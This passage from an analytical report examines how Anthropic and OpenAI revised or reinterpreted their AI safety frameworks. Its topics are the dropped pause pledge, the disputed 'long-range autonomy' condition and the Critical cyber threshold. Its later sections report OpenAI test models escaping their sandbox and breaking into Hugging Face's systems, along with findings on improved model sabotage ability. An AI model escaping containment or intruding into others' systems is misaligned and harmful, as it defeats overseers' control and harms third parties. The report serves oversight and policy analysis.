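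Anthropic's response to the lapses is more revealing. It doubled the evaluation interval to six months, replaced the tasks and the fixed buffer with more general requirements, and started tracking gaps in its techniques. Only the last of these made the company stricter with itself. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because the three-month deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic had said in 2023 that the deadline was meant to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning between major training runs. It did not claim that such improvements had slowed. It argued that better tests justified a longer gap, and readers who remember the deadline's original purpose can weigh that trade.

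### The end of the pledge to pause

The RSP committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind its ability to build models. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described this pledge as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Anthropic wrote in a statement around the UK's 2023 AI safety summit that missing an RSP deadline should directly affect a developer's ability to train models and ship products on time. The company had also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

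Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

This is an announced change of mind, not forgetting or reinterpretation. Anthropic had to know what the pledge required to argue that it no longer made sense, and it did not claim that the old wording had always allowed it to carry on while others raced ahead. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic's reasons are good, which outsiders can judge without access to private files.

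Earlier versions of the rules show how the argument from competition gained influence. In 2023, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a baseline that deliberately excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that it was not acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other models did. It allowed itself to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

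By October 2024, Anthropic had added a footnote with a much lower bar. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its contribution to the total risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The footnote prepared the way for dropping the pledge, but the changelog for that version does not mention it.

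In May 2025, Greenblatt predicted something like version 3.0. He expected that if Anthropic could not meet a requirement, it would do what its leaders thought best, whether by manoeuvring within the rules, amending them in defensible ways, or openly loosening them and citing other developers' worse precautions. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe this argument, but a critic anticipated it before they made it. If a company can find a reason to change a rule whenever the rule becomes hard to follow, the rule restrains it less than the wording suggests.

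A critic can also ask what had changed, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, because a company that stops when everyone stops loses no advantage over its competitors. The company's best answer is that one developer's pause would do little for safety if less careful developers took the lead, and that it had expected its example or government regulation to persuade or force the others to make similar commitments. A reader can assess both positions as policy without deciding whether anyone at Anthropic was sincere.

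In 2025, Obsolete argued that companies should clearly separate clarifying a detail from abandoning a commitment. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 only partly did this. On its revisions page, Anthropic called the new version a "comprehensive rewrite", linked to its reasons, and described the new safety roadmaps and risk reports it would publish. It did not mention there that it had dropped its pledge to pause. Five weeks later, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company is.

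### Tighter and looser changes

For the direction test, the table includes both disputed and undisputed changes. It covers the versions up to February 2026, with a model release close to each.

| Version | Model release close to it | Tighter | Looser | Did Anthropic list the loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | Claude 2, two months earlier | First version | None | Not applicable |
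| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | Threshold for AI research; reports to the board and the Trust; yearly outside review of compliance | Longer evaluation interval; no fixed buffer; weaker ASL-4 promise; allowance for reckless rivals | Mostly, but not the last two |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks earlier | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | ASL-4 promise dropped | In the changelog, not on the website |
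| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | None | Sophisticated insiders excluded | In both places, as "minor" on the website |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month | Published safety roadmaps and risk reports | Pledge to pause dropped | The website linked to the reasons without naming the pledge |

Version 2.0 was the most mixed revision. Apart from the changes in the table, Anthropic set up anonymous reporting of breaches with protection from retaliation, and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. But early signs of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, no longer automatically triggered higher safeguards. Anthropic also described its ASL-3 safeguards in terms of outcomes instead of specific measures. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online commentary, said at the time that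 the deployment safeguards had become "more meta", closer to a promise to make a case for safety later.

Anthropic tended to tighten reporting, oversight and thresholds that its models had not reached, and to loosen provisions that already bound it or soon would. One would expect this pattern if commercial pressure influenced the revisions. It could also be innocent, since a company discovers that a provision is impractical only when it tries to apply it. But experience should also reveal that some provisions are too weak, so if the innocent explanation were right, one would expect Anthropic to have tightened some provisions just as they began to bind.

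At least once, Anthropic made a commitment outside the text of the RSP that went against its immediate interest. By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and the judgment was becoming more subjective than it liked. It could have relied on that judgment alone, but it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the first of these, on Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Applying ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them also went against the company's immediate interest, although the RSP required it.

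Changelogs are good evidence against forgetting, since whoever writes an entry must know the old text. They are weaker evidence that a company has disclosed everything, because the company chooses what to list and how to label it. Anthropic had promised to record any differences, yet in version 2.0 it introduced its list as "the most notable changes". It also used the heading "Clarified" for an entry that removed a commitment to protect against some kinds of attack under ASL-2. The entry stated the removal plainly, but a reader skimming the headings would have missed it. A redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked, avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which changes matter. Anthropic offers redlines on its website for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contained most of the large changes.

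Three smaller revisions followed version 3.0. Version 3.2 (April 2026) strengthened oversight by allowing the Trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (May 2026) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but it is unclear from this description whether the threshold rose or fell.

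In version 3.1, Anthropic resolved a real ambiguity in its own favour. Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. A model would probably double productivity first, since progress also depends on computing power, so that reading would trigger the safeguards sooner. Anthropic chose the overall rate. Its older text supports this looser reading, though an outsider who didn't know about that text would consider the choice convenient. In October 2024, 16 months before the question came up, Anthropic had defined the same threshold by growth in the effective computing power used to train the world's most capable model.

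## OpenAI's "long-range autonomy" condition

Anthropic settled the meaning of an unclear threshold in 2026, and a definition it had published 16 months earlier supported its choice. OpenAI made a similar choice on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that a safeguard in its Preparedness Framework applied only to models capable of "long-range autonomy", and that this was what it had meant. Outsiders can read the provision, but not what its drafters wrote to one another about it.

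### The provision and the risk beside it

OpenAI's then-current *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) divided dangerous capabilities into Tracked Categories, which the company believed it could measure, and Research Categories, which needed more study or mattered mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. Cybersecurity was a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy was a Research Category. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out, without a human directing it, a series of actions long enough to mount something like a serious cyberattack.

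A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A table in the framework lists each level's risks in one column and the safeguards in the next. OpenAI listed two risks for High cyber capability. The first was that people would use the model to launch many more attacks. The second was that the model itself, if it could get past sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring, could "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

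In the safeguards column, OpenAI required security controls, protection against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The autonomy condition appears only in the description of the risk, and the dispute is about whether it also applies to the misalignment safeguard.

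### The clarification and the complaint

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of its release that Sam Altman had announced this on X. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the label as a precaution. This made the misalignment safeguard relevant for the first time.

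OpenAI then added a note to the card saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguard covered any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguard applied only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

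OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes. It also said that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Under the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to build better monitoring, find another way to satisfy the provision, or limit its own staff's use of the model.

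The Midas Project complained within days that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. According to Nolan, the group also argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group thought that even if the provision was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

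OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. A spokesperson said that, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The experts included the Safety Advisory Group, the OpenAI staff who recommend which safeguards a model needs. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the provision "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

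### What the text supports

OpenAI's reading has a basis in the framework. In the section on choosing safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it would first identify the ways a risk could materialise in a particular deployment, then find safeguards for each. If a model can cause the internal risk only when it has long-range autonomy, a model without that autonomy needs no safeguard against that risk. OpenAI also did not invent the connection for the launch, since the phrase "in conjunction with" dates from April 2025, ten months earlier.

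The critics can answer that the drafters wrote conditions into the safeguards column when they wanted them there. Safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. The drafters could have added an autonomy condition but did not. They also had a plausible reason to leave it out, since OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a capability it was still learning to measure, and a safeguard that depends on a capability no one can measure may never take effect.

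A separate table of possible responses to each Research Category complicates both sides' arguments. Beside long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that if a model has High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report. This probably means that a model needs the report if it has both long-range autonomy and a High capability, although the sentence taken alone seems to cover every High model. The other responses in the table mostly make sense only if OpenAI has found the capability in question. For example, OpenAI would be unlikely to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category before it had reason to worry about it.

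If so, OpenAI's reading makes the cybersecurity provision largely redundant. A model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy would already need a misalignment report under the other table, so the drafters had little reason to require misalignment safeguards again for cybersecurity alone. The provision adds something substantial only if it also applies to models without long-range autonomy. Lawyers often prefer a reading under which every provision has some effect. That argument is weaker for a company policy, because committees repeat themselves, and the two provisions don't match exactly, since one requires a report and the other requires safeguards.

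The best evidence for the stricter reading is in an appendix, where OpenAI gives examples of how it might show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One example is to claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, supported by long-range autonomy tests. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the safeguard. If it also exempted a model from the safeguard, OpenAI would have little reason to list it.

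Much of the practical difference between the readings is in the burden of proof. Under the stricter one, OpenAI could have used GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company only after showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy or that other protections were good enough. Under the looser one, it could go ahead unless it found that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting the stricter requirement because it had no robust tests for it.

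The critics' reading of the text is stronger, but OpenAI's is still reasonable. A reasonable reading would probably have protected a defendant in SuperValu's position before 2023. Under the Supreme Court's approach, it also matters what the people who approved the release believed, and that remains an open question.

### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on its own reading of the condition, OpenAI had to be right about the model's capabilities. Some of the evidence in its favour came from outside testers. The security company Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of realistic multi-stage cyber scenarios, and the model solved none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, published in November 2025, also reports an estimate by the research organisation METR that this earlier model could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. METR thought that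 models of this kind were unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months unless the trend changed, and that even 20 hours would be too little for a model to survive independently of its developers. GPT-5.3-Codex came out less than three months later, within that period.

Other evidence suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex had become more autonomous. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its immediate predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new findings on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones and warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly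 on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these, although Apollo's tests used short tasks and told the model to commit the sabotage.

OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently in the same card. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but it assumed that the model lacked it. One way to qualify as High is to automate a cyber operation from beginning to end, which is close to the definition of long-range autonomy, so a company that cannot rule out the first would have trouble ruling out the second. The definitions do differ, because long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and an automated attack may be short. A model can also qualify as High by finding and exploiting software flaws without running a whole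 operation. OpenAI could therefore have held both views honestly, but it needed to explain the different standards of proof and did not do so in the card.

### Documents from before the release

OpenAI's best evidence would be a statement of the condition from before February 2026. The April 2025 framework partly qualifies because it connects the risk with autonomy, but the dispute is about the safeguard. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states without any such condition that High models "must have safeguards" that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. This is weak evidence against OpenAI, since a short summary would probably leave out a condition attached to one safeguard in one category.

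The November 2025 card is a better place to look. OpenAI expected its models to reach High cyber capability "in the near future" and devoted a subsection to preparing for it. It reported that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards, but it didn't mention the misalignment safeguard for internal use or the condition. Staff who knew about the condition may have seen no need to state it. Staff who thought the safeguard was coming regardless would have had more reason to mention the safeguard, but may have planned for it privately.

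When OpenAI published the same card, it was already treating that model, like several before it, as High in biology. If the other table had required a misalignment report for every High model, one would expect the card to mention the report, but it doesn't. So OpenAI either read that table as requiring both capabilities or overlooked it. This is evidence of how the company understood a related provision before the dispute, but OpenAI had an interest in the looser reading, because the stricter one would have burdened its biology releases too.

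The February note states the intended meaning on OpenAI's behalf and doesn't name a drafter. Nolan's account of OpenAI's reply mentions the note but nothing older. OpenAI's case would be considerably stronger if another system card from those ten months, such as GPT-5's or GPT-5.2-Codex's, stated the condition, or if one of the drafters did so in a dated talk or interview.

"Recently realized" may be the most informative phrase in the note. Someone at OpenAI must have noticed that the provision could require more than the company was doing. That person may have been a drafter rereading old text, a lawyer checking compliance with California's new law, or an engineer who had assumed the safeguard applied and asked where it was. If it was the engineer, at least one person at the company shared the critics' interpretation, though that interpretation could still be wrong.

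Genuine forgetting is a less likely explanation than honest but careless drafting. The text was ten months old, and OpenAI claimed to know what it had meant. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, but leadership can reappoint them to preserve knowledge and experience. Still, the people who wrote the note may have inferred the intention from the description of the risk without asking anyone. In that case, "our intended meaning" would overstate what they knew.

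Records of the decision should exist if OpenAI followed its own rules. In the framework, it promised to document reports to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, and to let employees request summaries. It may also be possible to ask the people involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that the team's work passed to senior staff in other groups in July 2026 and that nobody appeared to have lost a job, although no single team now had an overview.

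### Timing and direction

The looser reading appeared on the day of the first launch that would have triggered the stricter one. The timing looks suspicious, but an honest drafter would also have been most likely to reread the provision at about this time, because OpenAI had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity and no earlier release could have raised the question.

The long preparations are a difficulty for OpenAI. It described its cyber safeguards as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort across the company, and it had been monitoring its own staff's use of coding models for five months. People preparing for High cyber capability should have read the short list of required safeguards early on. If they noticed the ambiguity then, they had time to amend the framework, but if they noticed it only in the last week, an explanation in the system card was a natural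 stopgap.

It is also hard to see why OpenAI didn't amend the text before the release, given that it had concluded the wording could mislead. The framework doesn't require outside approval for a change, only a review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership. Perhaps the staff wanted to settle the broader policy on internal deployment first, since OpenAI said this would be a core focus of future updates.

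For the direction test, the system card itself is a convenient sample, because OpenAI had to resolve several doubtful questions in it at once.

| Doubtful question | OpenAI's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached High in cybersecurity? | Treat it as High, because nobody can rule it out | Stricter |
| Does the misalignment safeguard apply without long-range autonomy? | No | Looser |
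| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | Treat it as lacking it | Looser |
| Would reviewing the model's actions afterwards be an adequate safeguard? | No, although the framework lists such reviews among its examples | Stricter |
| Should the universal jailbreaks that testers found delay the release? | No, OpenAI will fix them | Looser |
| If the model refuses a biology question in a test, does that count as a failure? | No, count it as a success so as not to underestimate the model | Stricter |

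The even split between three stricter answers and three looser ones is weak evidence that OpenAI was even-handed, because two of the stricter answers had little consequence for it. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, so counting refusals as successes changed nothing for this release. And once it had decided that the misalignment safeguard did not apply, it could admit without consequence that its monitoring would have fallen short. All three looser answers removed something that could have delayed the release or restricted the model's use. The sample also contains only questions that OpenAI chose to discuss.

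The High label is the exception, and it counts substantially in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI had an argument for withholding it, because it regarded passing all of its cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the model had failed Irregular's scenarios. The dispute about misalignment safeguards arose only because OpenAI applied the label, which also required it to monitor conversations, send some risky requests to a weaker model and ask some users to verify their identity. At NASA, by contrast, strict labels on the O-rings had little effect on whether the Shuttle flew.

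A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had the misuse protections ready and that the label advertised the model's capability, so the company accepted the duties it could meet and found a reason why the remaining one did not apply. That is possible, but the same pattern would result if the safeguard against misalignment was the newest part of the framework, because new safeguards are more likely to be unfinished and badly worded.

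### A calculation with invented numbers

The table below combines the tests in a calculation like those in earlier sections. All its numbers are invented to show which disagreements matter. The calculation compares motivated reinterpretation with an honest reading, which includes both careless drafting and genuine forgetting. The middle rows are likelihood ratios, and those above one favour motivated reinterpretation. One column uses assumptions generous to OpenAI and the other uses sceptical ones.

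| | Generous | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds that the reading was motivated | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| It appeared at the first High launch | 1 | 1.5 |
| The November 2025 card does not mention the condition | 1.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI chose the looser meaning of this text | 1 | 3 |
| The reading removed a safeguard that was not ready | 1.2 | 2 |
| OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution | 0.5 | 0.8 |
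| Final odds that the reading was motivated | 0.22 to 1 | 14.4 to 1 |
| Chance that the reading was motivated | 18% | 94% |

In the row about the text, suppose that motivated staff would choose the looser meaning nine times in ten. If honest staff who knew the drafters' intentions would choose it just as often, the ratio is 1. If they would choose it only three times in ten, because the appendix and the missing condition count against that meaning, the ratio is 3. For the label, the generous column assumes that a company looking for a way out would be half as likely as an honest one to volunteer for stricter treatment. The sceptical column assumes that such a company would be almost as likely to volunteer, because it had the misuse protections ready.

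The ratios matter more than the starting odds. An observer who starts at 1 to 1 but accepts the generous ratios ends at 40 per cent, while one who starts at 1 to 3 and accepts the sceptical ratios ends at 83 per cent. The biggest disagreement is over the text. Outsiders could narrow it by giving the framework to qualified readers who had not heard of the dispute and asking them which models need the safeguard.

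Some of the rows may also count the same fact twice. If nobody at OpenAI looked closely at the provision until the launch, that would explain both the timing and the silence in November. Leaving out the timing row lowers the sceptical result from 94 to 91 per cent. The generous result stays the same, because its ratio for timing is already 1.

Documents that OpenAI has not published could change both observers' views much more. The next table updates the results above with one new document at a time, again using invented ratios.

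| Document | Ratio | Generous: 18% becomes | Sceptical: 94% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment from the drafting in 2025 that states the condition | 1/12 | 2% | 55% |
| A comment from the drafting that rejects the condition, which the people who approved the 2026 note had read | 20 | 81% | over 99% |
| A plan from autumn 2025 that lists the safeguard as required, with no condition | 3 | 40% | 98% |
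| A drafter's statement today that the condition was intended | 1/2 | 10% | 88% |

Comments on the draft of that table would therefore be the most useful evidence on the list. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's files contain a comment stating the condition if the drafters intended it, and a 5% chance if the reading was a later, motivated invention. Finding such a comment would then divide the odds of motivated invention by 12. It would not completely clear the company, because staff who wanted a way out could have happened on the right interpretation without checking. A plan from the autumn matters less than one might expect, because an engineer might have taken the wording at face value and learned only later that the drafters meant something else. That would fit OpenAI's account of having "recently realized" the problem.

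A drafter's statement made now is much weaker evidence than her comment from 2025. She may still work for OpenAI, and she has since read the arguments. Even if she is sincere, her memory may have shifted toward the company's position, as the memory experiments suggest. If OpenAI has drafting comments that support its position, publishing one with the confidential parts removed would help its case more than any further explanation. It hasn't done so, but that is only weak evidence that the comments don't support it, since companies rarely publish drafts and lawyers usually advise against it while a regulator may be watching.

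### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gave the dispute legal consequences that the earlier disputes in this report lacked. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the law lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties, protects whistleblowers, and requires California to review it every year. The whistleblower protection matters because a current employee may be the most likely source of a drafting comment.

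Developers bound by the act can change their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change with a justification. OpenAI could therefore have limited the misalignment safeguard openly before the release if it was willing to defend the limit. A clarification has the advantage of needing no such justification, since by the company's own account nothing has changed. OpenAI gave a reason of sorts in the system card note, that the internal danger arises only with autonomy, but it left the framework's text as it was.

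The ban on misleading statements about compliance has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This combines the two tests that the courts disagreed about in SuperValu's case. The exception would not cover a sensible reading of the law that lawyers made up afterwards, or an absurd one that the company sincerely held. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law. If its reading was wrong, the exception might still cover that statement, provided that the people who approved it believed it.

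The exception covers statements, not the duty to follow the framework. If the stricter reading is correct, OpenAI may have broken that duty even if everyone involved was honest, and a regulator might never need to decide whether OpenAI's reading was motivated. Sincerity would still matter to any claim that OpenAI's statements were misleading. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

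California's AI law does little to make the relevant documents public. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. But this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the reports go to the state rather than the public. Adopting a doubtful reading of a framework causes no immediate injury, so it would not by itself require a report. Outsiders therefore have only the published framework and system cards, unless an investigator demands the drafts or an employee comes forward.

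### The argument from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, returning to his February complaint, told a reporter that OpenAI had excused itself then by denying that its model had long-range autonomy. He said the model behind the July attack plainly did, and asked what had happened to the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, added that the models had reportedly operated independently for days.

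Those models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their conduct does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. Johnston asks a different question, based on OpenAI's own reading of the condition. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. If the model also had long-range autonomy, it met both halves of the condition, and OpenAI's interpretation required the same misalignment safeguards as the critics' did.

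OpenAI could have argued that a test in a sandbox is not "large-scale internal deployment", or that it did not know before the incident how autonomous its models had become. Nolan reports neither argument, nor any other reply from OpenAI to the argument about the February condition. He reports only a general response to the incident, in which a spokesperson called it "unprecedented" and said that the company was conducting a thorough review with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

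The July evidence would help in judging OpenAI's sincerity if its files showed what it did about the condition between February and July. A company that believed in the condition had reason to develop a test for long-range autonomy, run it on each new model with High cyber capability, and prepare safeguards for when a model passed. OpenAI had said in February that it was accelerating work on all of this. Dated test results for GPT-5.6 would show whether staff checked for autonomy before they used the model widely. If they never checked, the condition served only to exempt GPT-5.3-Codex, as one would expect if OpenAI had adopted the reading for that launch. But an overstretched team that followed through poorly would leave much the same gap in the files.

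OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August, begun preparing another version of the framework. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and did not say there that a model must first show long-range autonomy. This is closer to what its critics had wanted in February, but it is poor evidence of what the provision originally meant, because even a company that had sincerely believed in the condition would have had good reason to stop relying on it after July.

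## OpenAI's Critical threshold and California's lawsuit

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a safeguard for models at the High level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one level above High, called Critical, for which the company made a much more demanding promise. In the summer of 2026, critics argued that OpenAI models had already reached Critical. The definition of Critical was unclear, and OpenAI had to decide what it required several times within a few weeks.

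### The definition and the promise to halt

OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave two ways for a model to become Critical in cybersecurity. The model could find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, and produce working exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

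OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard; the security practices listed in the framework are for High models. Read literally, the promise required work to stop until the standard was written.

Other passages make the promise less clear. OpenAI wrote that Critical models need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which implies that development can continue once those safeguards exist. It did not say whether "further development" meant work on that one model or on any equally capable model, whether it had to publish the new standard, or whether the halt applied when staff only suspected that a model was Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached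 this level, and could have answered these questions then.

### The models that broke into Hugging Face

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have safeguards that met a Critical standard before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition covered the models. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

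Johnston also pointed out the best argument on OpenAI's side, which is that "of all severity levels" may mean a model has to exploit even the most serious kinds of flaw, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. It was unclear whether the flaws in the July incident were that serious. But the phrase applies only to the part of the definition about exploits. A model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack. The doubts on that point are about how new the attack was, how well Hugging Face was defended, and how much of the plan came from the testers' instructions.

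OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. This early silence is weak evidence, because lawyers would probably have advised a company to say nothing in the first days of an investigation, whatever its staff believed. OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the more capable, unreleased model that had also taken part in the July incident.

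OpenAI may have thought it had no duty to announce an unreleased model's level, since it promised in the framework to publish results only for major deployments. But its promise to halt applies during development, whether or not it plans a release, so OpenAI could have been obliged to stop work on the model even if it had no duty to announce the level.

Critics did not have to show that this model met every part of the definition of Critical. OpenAI had applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule High out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote to comply with AI laws, describes the same precaution as the company's practice for capability thresholds. If OpenAI followed that practice in July, it needed grounds for believing that the unreleased model was below Critical. A capability report on that model from late July and the Safety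 Advisory Group's decision would show whether OpenAI had those grounds, or whether anyone had considered the question.

### The label for Astra

In the same August post, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

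These decisions interrupted OpenAI's work and took up computing power. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI also had a convenient reading available, because Johnston had pointed out the doubt about "all severity levels" in print 13 days before the August post, but it did not use that doubt to withhold the label. Its plain-language explanation of the threshold in September left out "all severity levels", although it gave the full definition further down.

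But the Critical label does not show how OpenAI interprets "all severity levels". OpenAI's evidence for the label included a working attack on a well-defended browser and another that took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. These attacks are close to the serious kind that Johnston thought the definition might require. So someone who held the most demanding interpretation of the phrase could have labelled Astra Critical and still thought that the July models fell short.

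OpenAI reported that Astra was a significant advance on GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, which is an honest reason to treat them differently. It also had a self-interested reason. Calling the July models Critical would have meant admitting that it had run a Critical model without the safeguards it had promised, whereas calling Astra Critical mainly committed it to precautions it could still take. Either reason would have led OpenAI to label Astra Critical and not the July models, so the sequence does little to show which one drove the decision. Results for the unreleased July model on the tests OpenAI used for Astra would help. If the July model scored nearly as well, the difference in capability would not explain the difference in treatment. The public criticism in July may also have made OpenAI more careful in August, in which case the label shows how the company behaves when outsiders are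 watching.

The promise to halt is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI did. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls while other work was on hold. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, it restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI published three posts between 7 August and 1 September but did not mention the promise to halt or explain how the pauses satisfied it in any of them.

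Forgetting is an unlikely reason for that omission. OpenAI reproduced the Critical definition almost word for word in two of the posts, and the framework puts the promise to halt in the same table row as the definition. The company does have a reasonable argument that it kept the promise. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and it restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. If those requirements are the Critical standard, the promise allowed the restart. But OpenAI has described them in blog posts without saying that they are that standard. Even on this argument, the company would have to explain why it kept training Astra on a smaller scale between 7 August and when the standard was ready.

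### What OpenAI removed and added in April 2025

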